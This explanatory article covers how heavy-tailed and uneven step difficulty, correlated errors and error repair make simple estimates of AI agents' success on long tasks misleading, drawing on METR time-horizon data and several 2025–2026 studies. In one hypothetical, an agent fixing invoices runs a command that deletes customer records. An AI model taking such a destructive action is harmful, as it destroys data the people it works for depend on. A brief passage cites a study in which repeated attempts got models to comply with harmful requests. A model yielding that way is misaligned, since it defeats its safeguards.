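# How heavy-tailed step difficulty undermines reliability estimates for long agentic tasks

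## How is an agent's reliability on long tasks estimated?

An AI agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it, and it acts through tools over many steps. Agents write and repair software, run experiments, search the web and operate other programs, and one task may take hundreds of actions. Companies that use agents, and researchers who study their risks, want to know beforehand how often an agent will finish a long task correctly, how long it will take and what it will cost. Testing on long tasks is slow and expensive, so evaluators often measure something easier, such as success on an average step or on shorter tasks, and use it to calculate the figures for long tasks.

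That calculation is sound when the steps of a task are similar. If a few steps are far harder, slower or more harmful than the others, the prediction can be badly wrong, either too high or too low. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its extreme values are common enough to dominate sums and averages. Whether the steps in an agent's task follow such a distribution is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for failure, time and harm.

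### Steps, runs and success rates

Suppose someone gives an agent an unfamiliar codebase and asks it to fix a bug that sometimes puts the wrong total on monthly invoices. The agent reads the bug report, searches for the code that computes totals, writes a small test that reproduces the error, works out the cause, edits the code, runs the existing tests and submits the change. Each of these is a step, or unit of work within the task. Some researchers instead count every tool call as a step, such as running a command or opening a file, while others count subtasks such as "reproduce the error". Per-step success is the probability that the agent gets a step right given that it got the earlier ones right, and a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a step.

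The steps in this example vary in difficulty. Opening a file almost never fails. Finding the cause of the error may take one glance, or the agent may fail to find it at all if the error appears only when two rare conditions coincide.

A run is one complete attempt at a task. An AI model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. For the invoice bug, the method might be a program that checks the totals on a hundred sample accounts. An agent's benchmark success rate is the share of runs that pass, averaged over the tasks.

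An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never the other half. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports a case in between on its method page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

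### Multiplying the steps

The simplest estimate assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. With p = 99%, it completes a 10-step task 90.4% of the time, a 100-step task 36.6% of the time, and a 500-step task 0.66% of the time. Small changes in p have a large effect on long tasks. Raising p to 99.9% increases the success rate on the 500-step task to 61%.

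If a task needs every step to succeed, its success probability is exactly p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where p₁ is the probability of getting the first step right, p₂ is the probability of getting the second right given that the first was, and so on. This holds whether or not the steps are independent. The estimate becomes approximate when a single number p replaces all n probabilities.

One can also use the formula to infer per-step success from the completion rate on whole tasks. An agent that completes half of its 100-step tasks has an implied per-step success rate of 99.3%, and if that rate held for longer tasks, the agent would complete about 3% of those with 500 steps. The per-step rate here is not measured from individual steps, and is used only to extrapolate from one task length to another.

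Agents also catch some of their own mistakes, which complicates the choice of p. In the invoice example, the agent may revise the code after a test fails. The formula can account for this if "right" means right after any repairs. If p is instead the fraction of single tool calls that are free of error, p^n will be too low, because many errors will not end the run.

### Measuring length in human time

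The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length because it depends on the agent. One agent may rewrite a file in one go where another makes twenty small edits. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. They used this to define the time horizon, METR's best-known measure, as the task length at which an agent's estimated success rate equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%.

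METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. It sets the task's human time at the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a typical value found by averaging on a logarithmic scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. The agent then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's later practice. A program scores each run as a success or failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the passing mark at a level that represents human performance.

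The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues use the logistic formula

success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where t is the human time of the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the agent's results. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its curve passes through 80% at 24 minutes and through 20% at 10 hours, a factor of five in each direction. That spacing is realistic for the models in the original study: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

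The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its upper and lower parts cannot move independently. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent measurement, and that better performance on the tasks an agent seldom solves can lower it. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which Kwa estimated would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time and scoring errors well below 1%.

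Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a general definition of the time horizon that does not depend on the logistic formula, whose fit they dispute. The agent's success curve at human time t is its average success rate over all tasks in a large pool with that human time, easy and hard alike. The horizon at level q is the human time at which the curve equals q.

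A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also varies with the kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software work. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR treats solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, can be a long task.

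The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families of related tasks among them, and note that an expert set the human time for 29% of the tasks because METR had no valid timings.

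Data are scarcest for the longest tasks. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on this suite was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

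### Hazard and survival

A time horizon and the p^n estimate both describe how success falls with task length, and both can be described using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The survival curve gives the probability that a run has not failed by each point in a task. The hazard is the rate of failure at a point, given no failure before it. If 100 runs start and 10 fail at the first step, the hazard there is 10% and the survival curve falls to 90%. If 9 of the remaining 90 fail at the second step, the hazard is again 10% and the curve falls to 81%.

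When the hazard is the same at every step, an agent that survives each step with probability p survives n steps with probability p^n. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data, using minutes of human time instead of steps. A constant hazard per minute makes the success rate fall exponentially with task length, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model therefore implies a hazard of about 1.2% per minute and a 25% success rate on tasks twice that long, because doubling the length squares the success rate.

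This model has the advantage of giving the same answer however one divides the task. An hour of work can be treated as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute subtasks, or a 20-minute subtask followed by forty one-minute ones. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which comes to 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 15 minutes, and Ord attributes the difference to noise. He claims only that the hazard appears to be roughly constant, and he leaves open whether this holds for other collections of tasks.

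METR scores the finished work, so its results show how often agents succeed on one-hour and eight-hour tasks, but not when failures occur within an eight-hour task. Reading these success rates as a survival curve therefore assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

### Averages and heavy tails

Suppose five steps of the invoice task take 1, 1, 2, 3 and 43 minutes. The median, the middle value once sorted, is 2 minutes. The mean, the total divided by the number of steps, is 10 minutes. Both are correct summaries, but only the mean gives the right total when you multiply it by five. Quantiles describe other points in the distribution. The 99% quantile is the value that 99% of steps do not exceed, and the median is the 50% quantile.

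How far the mean tells one what to expect from the slowest steps depends on the shape of the distribution. Three standard shapes show the range:

- In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, values cluster symmetrically around the mean, and large deviations quickly become so rare that one can ignore them.
- In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This shape tends to arise when many independent factors multiply one another, as when a confusing error message doubles the time for a step and missing documentation doubles it again.
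- In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α sets how fast the tail thins out. With α = 1.5, doubling x divides the chance by 2.8, however large x already is.

The table compares step durations under the three distributions, each with a mean of 10 minutes. The normal has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the lognormal has a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, and the Pareto has α = 1.5.

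| Shape | Median | 99% quantile | 99.99% quantile | Share of total time in the slowest 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 min | 17 min | 21 min | 1.8% |
| Lognormal | 6.1 min | 62 min | 250 min | 9.2% |
| Pareto | 5.3 min | 72 min | 1,547 min | 22% |

An evaluator who knew only the mean could not tell the rows apart. The lognormal and the Pareto also have similar medians and 99% quantiles, but one step in ten thousand lasts longer than about four hours under the lognormal and about 26 hours under the Pareto.

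Strictly, a distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. The lognormal and Pareto distributions meet this definition, but the normal distribution does not. The exponential distribution is the boundary case. Its hazard is constant, so if step durations follow it, a step that has already run for an hour has the same expected time left as one that has just begun. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, a step that has run for an hour will need another two hours on average.

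An agent's steps can vary this way in how likely they are to fail, how long they take or how much they cost, and how much harm they do. Later sections cover these separately because each affects the final result differently.

An agent's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of success at each step. A step's chance of failure cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it cannot exceed 100%. Difficulty is therefore better measured by the negative logarithm of the step's success probability, −ln p. This measure has no upper limit, and its sum over the steps is the negative logarithm of the chance of completing the whole task. A step with a 50% chance of success has a difficulty of 0.69, as much as 69 steps with a 99% chance, at about 0.01 each.

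Durations and costs add up, at least when steps run one after another, so one very slow step can take up most of a run's time even if the agent eventually gets it right. A step can also do harm without being difficult or slow. While fixing the invoices, the agent might run a command that deletes the customer records. The command takes a second and works as designed, so it could look like an ordinary step in any measure of the agent's speed or per-step success.

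## What goes wrong when one typical step stands for all of them?

The p^n estimate replaces n different probabilities with a single number. Its best-known use is an argument against language models, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token, or short piece of text, that a model writes has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of being entirely right, and a much longer answer has almost none. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. An agent with p = 99% has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with p = 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693, so a small gain per step can make the feasible task ten times longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding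 "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

When steps differ in difficulty, the size and direction of the error depend on how the hard steps are spread across tasks. If every task contains the same mix of easy and hard steps, a reliability estimate based on the average step is too high. If some tasks contain most of the hard steps and others contain almost none, the estimate is too low, sometimes by a large factor.

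### Hard steps inside one task

Write the difficulty of step i as h_i = −ln p_i, as in the previous section. The probability of completing the task is then

exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

Suppose an agent attempts a 100-step task, succeeding 99.9% of the time on each of 95 steps and 80% of the time on each of the other five. The 95 easy steps have a combined difficulty of 0.10 and the five hard steps have a combined difficulty of 1.12. The total is 1.21, so the agent completes the task 30% of the time. The five hard steps account for 92% of the total difficulty.

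An evaluator who used the median step's success rate, 99.9%, would predict a 90% chance of completing the task. That prediction would stay at 90% even if the agent's chance on each hard step were 10% instead of 80%, because the median doesn't depend on how hard those steps are. Using the mean success rate, 98.9%, gives a prediction of 33%, which is much closer but still too high.

For a fixed mix of independent steps, using the mean success rate for every step overestimates the chance that they all succeed, unless the rates are equal. Two steps that each succeed 75% of the time will both succeed about 56% of the time. If one step always succeeds and the other succeeds half the time, the mean is still 75%, but both succeed only 50% of the time. This happens because, for a given mean, a product is largest when its factors are equal.

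The gap between 33% and 30% is small because the hard steps in this example are only moderately hard. Suppose instead the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on 99 steps and 10% of the time on the last one. The mean success rate per step is then 99.0%, which predicts that the agent will complete the task 37% of the time, but it does so only 9% of the time. One step in a hundred can lower the mean by at most one percentage point, even though its difficulty h has no upper limit. Averaging h over the steps avoids this problem if the evaluator has a good estimate of h for the hardest ones.

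Arbuzov and colleagues use unequal steps to argue that success falls more slowly with length than p^n implies. They divide the tokens of a text into a few key tokens, which depend on distant context and have a high error rate, and a large majority that the model almost always gets right. With k key tokens among n, the probability of a correct text is about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. But unequal error rates do not slow the decay by themselves. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, success still falls exponentially. The slower decay comes from two further assumptions: that key tokens become relatively rarer in longer texts, and that the error rate on the rest approaches zero as context accumulates. Arbuzov and colleagues present the first of these as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured k and both error rates together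 on one benchmark.

The hypothesis matters a great deal for long tasks. Suppose the example with five hard steps in 100 is extended to 400 steps. The agent succeeds 0.8% of the time if the number of hard steps grows in proportion to length, to 20, 7% if it grows with the square root of length, to 10, and 22% if it stays at five. An evaluator who has only seen 100-step tasks cannot tell which of these applies.

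### Hard tasks among easy ones

Now suppose that difficulty varies between tasks but not between the steps within a task. The agent succeeds at 99.99% of steps in half of the tasks and 98% in the other half. Over 100 steps, it completes 99% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, for an average of 56%. Applying the mean step success rate of 98.995% to every step gives a prediction of 36%.

The underestimate grows with task length. At 500 steps, the agent still completes 95% of the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 48%. The mean per-step rate gives an estimate of 0.6%. Inferring the per-step rate from task completion rates also produces an underestimate. An evaluator who observed 56% completion at 100 steps and assumed a constant rate would predict 5.6% at 500.

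The reason is Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upward, the average of its values at several points is at least as high as its value at the average point. The curve p^100 bends this way, staying nearly flat for most of its length and then rising steeply near p = 1. The average success rate of the easy and hard tasks is 56%, but the curve gives 36% at their average p, so the estimate is too low. Within a task, the same inequality makes the estimate too high. The curve −ln p also bends upward, so the average difficulty of a set of steps is at least the difficulty of their average step, and success is lower than the estimate.

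Arranging the same steps in different ways shows both effects. Each task in the table has 100 steps. In every row, 95% of all steps succeed 99.9% of the time and the other 5% succeed 80% of the time.

| Where the hard steps are | Prediction from the mean step | True average success |
|---|---|---|
| Five in every task | 33% | 30% |
| Scattered at random over all tasks | 33% | 33% |
| All in the same 5% of tasks | 33% | 86% |

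In the middle row, each step independently has a 5% chance of being hard. Treating every step as having the mean success rate then gives exactly the right average success rate for the tasks, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. The median task has five hard steps and succeeds 30% of the time, but tasks with only one or two hard steps raise the average to 33%.

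Ord uses a related argument to explain a difference between people and AI agents in METR's data. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. If their risk of failure per minute were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes. But the data also combine people of different ability, and even if each person's success rate fell exponentially with task length, the group's average would fall more slowly.

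### What correlated errors do

Researchers disagree about whether p^n is too high or too low when errors are correlated. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit on success, on the grounds that an error at one step makes the next step harder. This does not hold in general. Suppose each of two steps fails 10% of the time. Both succeed 81% of the time if the failures are independent, 90% if the steps always fail together, and 80% if they never fail together. An early error may well make later steps harder, but when a single error ruins the task, further errors don't affect whether it succeeds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, take the more accurate view that dependence can push success well above or below p^n.

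*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured gap in which models did better than predicted. It tested 19 models on workflows in which an agent calls a series of simulated web services. The models attempted each subtask alone and also chains of up to 20 subtasks. Multiplying the success rates for single subtasks predicts that models would complete 41% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74%. These figures leave out two simulated environments in which no model passed the longest chain.

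The differences between tasks described above explain little of this gap, because Wan and colleagues calculated the prediction separately for each model and each environment. They suggest two other causes. A model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the later part too, so its failures cluster. The scoring is also more lenient for chains, since it checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. This second cause could be large, because the median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made only 14 calls, which suggests that agents often skipped subtasks that the prediction counts as necessary. The result is good evidence against multiplying single-subtask success rates on this benchmark, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from correlated failures.

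*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction for Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed 22%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to correlated errors and notes that runs on longer tasks failed earlier. For GLM-4.5 Air, for instance, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks had harder steps from the beginning, in which case the success rate on short tasks can't be extrapolated to them.

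The same data also show the usual gap, in which actual success is higher than the formula predicts. Averaged over all ten models in the study, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas the formula predicts 34%, the fourth power of 76.3%. Averaging over strong and weak models has the same effect as averaging over easy and hard tasks, so the formula can be too high for one model and too low for the group.

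### When step difficulty has a heavy tail

So far the hard steps have had a fixed difficulty. Suppose instead that the difficulties h are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, so that the chance that h exceeds x is (m/x)^α. If α is below 1, the tail is so heavy that h has no finite mean.

Suppose, for example, that α = 0.5 and m = 0.00001. The agent then succeeds at least 99.996% of the time on half of all steps. About one step in 316 has a difficulty above 1, so the agent succeeds on it less than 37% of the time. One in 1,000 has a difficulty above 10, and the agent succeeds on it less than once in 20,000 attempts.

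The hardest step in a task of n steps typically has a difficulty near the level that one step in n exceeds. Setting (m/x)^α, the share of steps harder than x, equal to 1/n gives x = m × n^(1/α), so with α = 0.5, doubling the number of steps makes the hardest one four times as difficult. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) shows that the sum of such difficulties grows at the same rate as the largest of them, although the rest of the sum never becomes negligible. With α = 0.5, the sum is on average twice the largest difficulty. The median task's difficulty therefore grows with the square of its length, and its chance of success falls faster than exponentially as length increases.

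The average success rate over tasks, by contrast, falls exponentially with the number of steps n, no matter how heavy the tail is. Because the steps are independent, it equals the mean per-step success rate, here 99.44%, raised to the power n. The table compares the two, using the scaling constants for Pareto sums from *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021), a population genetics paper.

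| Steps | Prediction from the median step | Success on the median task | Average success over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 71% | 57% |
| 200 | 99.2% | 25% | 33% |
| 400 | 98.4% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 800 | 96.9% | less than one in a billion | 1.1% |

At 400 steps, an agent that almost always fails the median task still completes 11% of tasks on average. Tasks with no very hard step (none with a difficulty above 1) make up about 28% of the 400-step tasks but account for 89% of the successes.

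Averages and typical values often differ like this when random factors multiply. In *Lecture 4*, Young (2009) gives the example of a stock that doubles each year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. After 30 years, its average value is about six times the starting price, but the chance of at least breaking even is only one in nine. *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching text on simulation, explains that rare events largely determine the average of a product, so small samples tend to misjudge it. A sample of a dozen long tasks could easily include none of the few that an agent can complete.

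A heavy tail in the strict sense is not enough to produce this behaviour. If α is above 1, h has a finite mean, and the hardest step becomes a negligible part of the total as tasks get longer. The median task's success then falls roughly exponentially, at a rate set by the mean of h. The same is true of the lognormal distribution, which also has a heavy tail and a finite mean. In both cases the mean can still be hard to estimate, because it may depend on rare steps that an evaluator has never seen.

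Some evidence exists on how common near-impossible problems are, but it concerns whole problems, not the steps of a task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a model makes many attempts at each problem and needs to succeed only once. They used data from small language models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to get several companies' models to comply with 159 harmful requests. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over problems, however, the failure rate usually shrank much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens only when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero, so that a few problems with tiny success rates determine the average.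 One exception was Llama 3 8B, which eventually complied with every harmful request and showed no power law in its average failure rate.

The paper calls such distributions heavy-tailed, which is reasonable for p but does not carry over to h. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b, then the share with a difficulty above y is proportional to e^(−by). This tail is exponential, which is the boundary case in the strict definition of heavy-tailed. A Pareto tail in h would require far more problems at the extreme. With b = 0.5, problems with a success rate below one in a trillion are a thousandth as common as those with a success rate below one in a million. If h had a Pareto tail with α = 0.5, they would be only 29% less common. No realistic number of attempts could measure success rates that low, so evidence for a Pareto tail in h would be hard to get even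 if the tail existed.

### Steps the agent can never do

An agent may be unable to complete some steps at all. It may lack a password, be unable to read a certain kind of diagram, or always misunderstand a particular instruction. Such a step has zero probability of success and infinite difficulty. If a task has 99 steps that never fail and one that always does, the mean success rate per step is 99%. Applying that rate to all 100 steps gives a 37% chance of completing the task, but the agent will never complete it.

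Across many tasks, however, the prediction can be exactly right. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being impossible for the agent, and the agent always succeeds on the others. It completes 37% of 100-step tasks, as does an agent with a random 1% chance of failing at every step. The two agents have the same average success rate at every task length, so that rate cannot be used to tell them apart.

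The agent with random errors has a 37% chance of completing each 100-step task, while the agent with impossible steps always completes 37% of the tasks and never completes the rest. For the second agent, the median task is certain to succeed up to 68 steps and certain to fail from 69 onward. Young gives a more extreme example, where each factor in a product is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average product is 1 for any number of factors, but with many factors almost every product is 0.

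Running an agent again after a failure helps only if the failure came from a random error rather than a step the agent can't do. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time and others only sometimes in METR's tests, which suggests that real agents face both kinds of failure.

### What if the agent repairs its mistakes?

A common and correct objection to p^n is that agents notice and fix many of their errors. If an agent makes an error at 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors before they do damage, 0.1% of steps end in a lasting failure. The agent then completes a 100-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair. In general, if e is the error rate and r is the share of errors repaired, per-step success is 1 − e(1 − r).

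Wang and colleagues describe a slightly more detailed model in which repair takes time. A run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that share rises to about 60%. The parameters are invented, but the example shows how strongly the outcome of long runs depends on the recovery rate.

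Both models use a single repair rate, which can mislead in the same way as a single success rate. An agent that finds a step hard may also find it hard to see what went wrong or to think of another approach. In the earlier example, 95 steps have a 0.1% error rate and five have a 20% error rate. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors on both kinds of step, it completes the task 90% of the time. If it instead repairs 99% of its errors on easy steps and 20% of those on hard steps, it completes the task only 42% of the time.

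Most of the agent's own errors occur on the five hard steps, and it repairs only 27% of the errors it makes. An evaluator could easily miss this by planting an error at each step in turn and averaging the results, which would give a repair rate of 95%. Combined with the average error rate of 1.1%, that figure predicts that the agent will complete the task 95% of the time. Using 27% instead gives a prediction of 45%, close to the true 42%. Evaluators therefore have to measure the repair rate on errors that agents make on their own, in the proportions in which they make them.

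Some older results suggest that repair becomes less likely after a first failure. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a 2024 system that used GPT-4 to edit code. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. This is probably both because edits that fail once are more likely to be hard ones and because a failed attempt may leave the agent with misleading information. Current agents are much stronger, so these percentages are a poor guide to their performance, but with any agent, the steps that fail once would be harder on average.

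Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents, using an AI model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, information that contradicted the error was available before the task failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it excludes every run that an agent repaired and can't be used to estimate how often agents repair errors.

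Majority voting is another way to repair errors. The agent generates several answers for a step and uses the most common one. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, three votes raise the step's success rate to 97%. But if each answer has only a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers agree with one another, three votes lower the success rate to 35%, and 101 votes lower it to about 2%.

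Voting has worked well where steps are similar. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, and found that the error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks increased. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. They gave the models the correct strategy and asked for each move in a separate call. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer, so more votes did not help. The hard moves differed between models.

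Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these moves by having the model predict several moves ahead, so it could notice when a bad move led to a contradiction. With o4-mini, deciding one move at a time failed on puzzles longer than 143 moves, while looking ahead solved puzzles of 195 moves. Looking ahead made the model slightly worse on easy moves but better on the hardest ones, so a test on an average move would have favoured the wrong method.

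The million-step study estimated per-step success from a random subset of steps. This takes little compute and works well when no step is much harder than the others. But if the model consistently got ten of the million steps wrong, a random sample of 1,000 steps would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

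## What do experiments that score every step show?

Success can fall with task length because some steps are much harder than others, because an agent becomes less accurate as a run goes on, or both. Results for whole tasks can't separate these explanations, so several research groups have scored individual steps or looked for the step where a run went wrong. They found signs of both, though many of the tasks were artificial and most of the models were older or smaller than those behind today's best agents.

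Step scores are easy to misread. Per-step success is the chance of getting a step right when all earlier steps were right, but studies often report the share of all runs that got a given step right, including runs that had already gone wrong. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 50% after it. On average, it gets step 100 right only 68% of the time, but it still has a 37% chance of getting all 100 steps right, the same as if errors had no effect on later steps. Multiplying the average scores at each of the 100 steps would put that chance at less than one in a billion.

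### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment in which all the steps are nearly alike. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt also explains exactly what to do, so the model needs neither outside knowledge nor a plan. The steps get only slightly harder as the total grows, so any further fall in accuracy over a run must have another cause.

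Accuracy fell over successive turns in tests of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models were almost perfect at looking up words or adding two numbers as separate tasks, so the errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

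To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were right, which suggests that a longer text alone made the task harder. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after correct answers but still got worse after incorrect ones. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It may occur because language models learn to continue the text they are given, including a pattern of mistakes.

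Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it affects the outcome only in tasks where the agent can recover from an error. The decline in accuracy after correct answers lowers the chance of a flawless run.

Models that reason before answering seem to avoid self-conditioning. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. In a test of how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Because current agents mostly use reasoning models, self-conditioning in this narrow sense may be weak in them. But an agent's mistake can also leave a broken file or a wrong note in its working environment, and reasoning afresh on each turn doesn't remove those.

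Mistakes also cluster in realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, used a computer's command line or analysed biological data. In the software and command-line runs, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

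That ratio overstates how much one error causes the next, because some runs have more errors throughout. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate per step in 90% of runs and a 50% error rate in the other 10%, and errors within each run are independent. Across all runs, a step after an error is still about 12 times as likely to be wrong as a step after a success. Errors in Rahman and colleagues' runs probably cluster both because some runs are more error-prone and because errors lead to further errors. The team used an AI model to sort mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones, and found that consequences made up a larger share of errors later in a run. A second AI model agreed only moderately with that sorting.

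### Accuracy that holds and then collapses

When success follows p^n, each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so the largest drops in percentage points come first. In several experiments, accuracy instead stayed high up to some length and then fell quickly.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula for this. They studied repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text affects a model's next one. A model adding two long numbers should attend only to the current pair of digits and the carry, but they suggest that it also attends slightly to irrelevant digits, which shifts its internal result away from the right one. This shift grows as the text gets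 longer, and it changes the output only when it is large enough for a wrong token to be the closest match.

They assume that the largest push during a task has q independent components, each normally distributed across inputs, with a spread proportional to the task's length c. The probability that the whole output is right is then

accuracy = P(X < q / (r × c²)),

where X is the sum of q squared standard normal variables and r measures the model's noise. (The formula also extends to values of q that are not whole numbers.) Most of the fall in accuracy comes around c = 1/√r. For the model DeepSeek R1 reversing lists, they estimate q at 4.2 and r at 0.000227, which puts the fall around 66 items. The fitted formula gives an accuracy of 99.95% for 30 items, 70% for 60 and 12% for 120. An evaluator who tested only 30-item lists and assumed a constant error rate would predict 99.8% for 120 items.

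Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula followed the measured accuracy closely in most of the 24 model-task combinations, while a constant, independent error rate fitted poorly. They estimated q and r separately for each combination, so the results support the shape of the curve but don't show that it can predict accuracy on a new task. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model changes its method as the numbers get longer. The formula fitted well once the prompt specified which method to use.

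The explanation is that error rises because noise increases with length. But Raju and Netrapalli scored whole outputs, so their data can't show at which step the errors occur or whether some steps are much harder than others.

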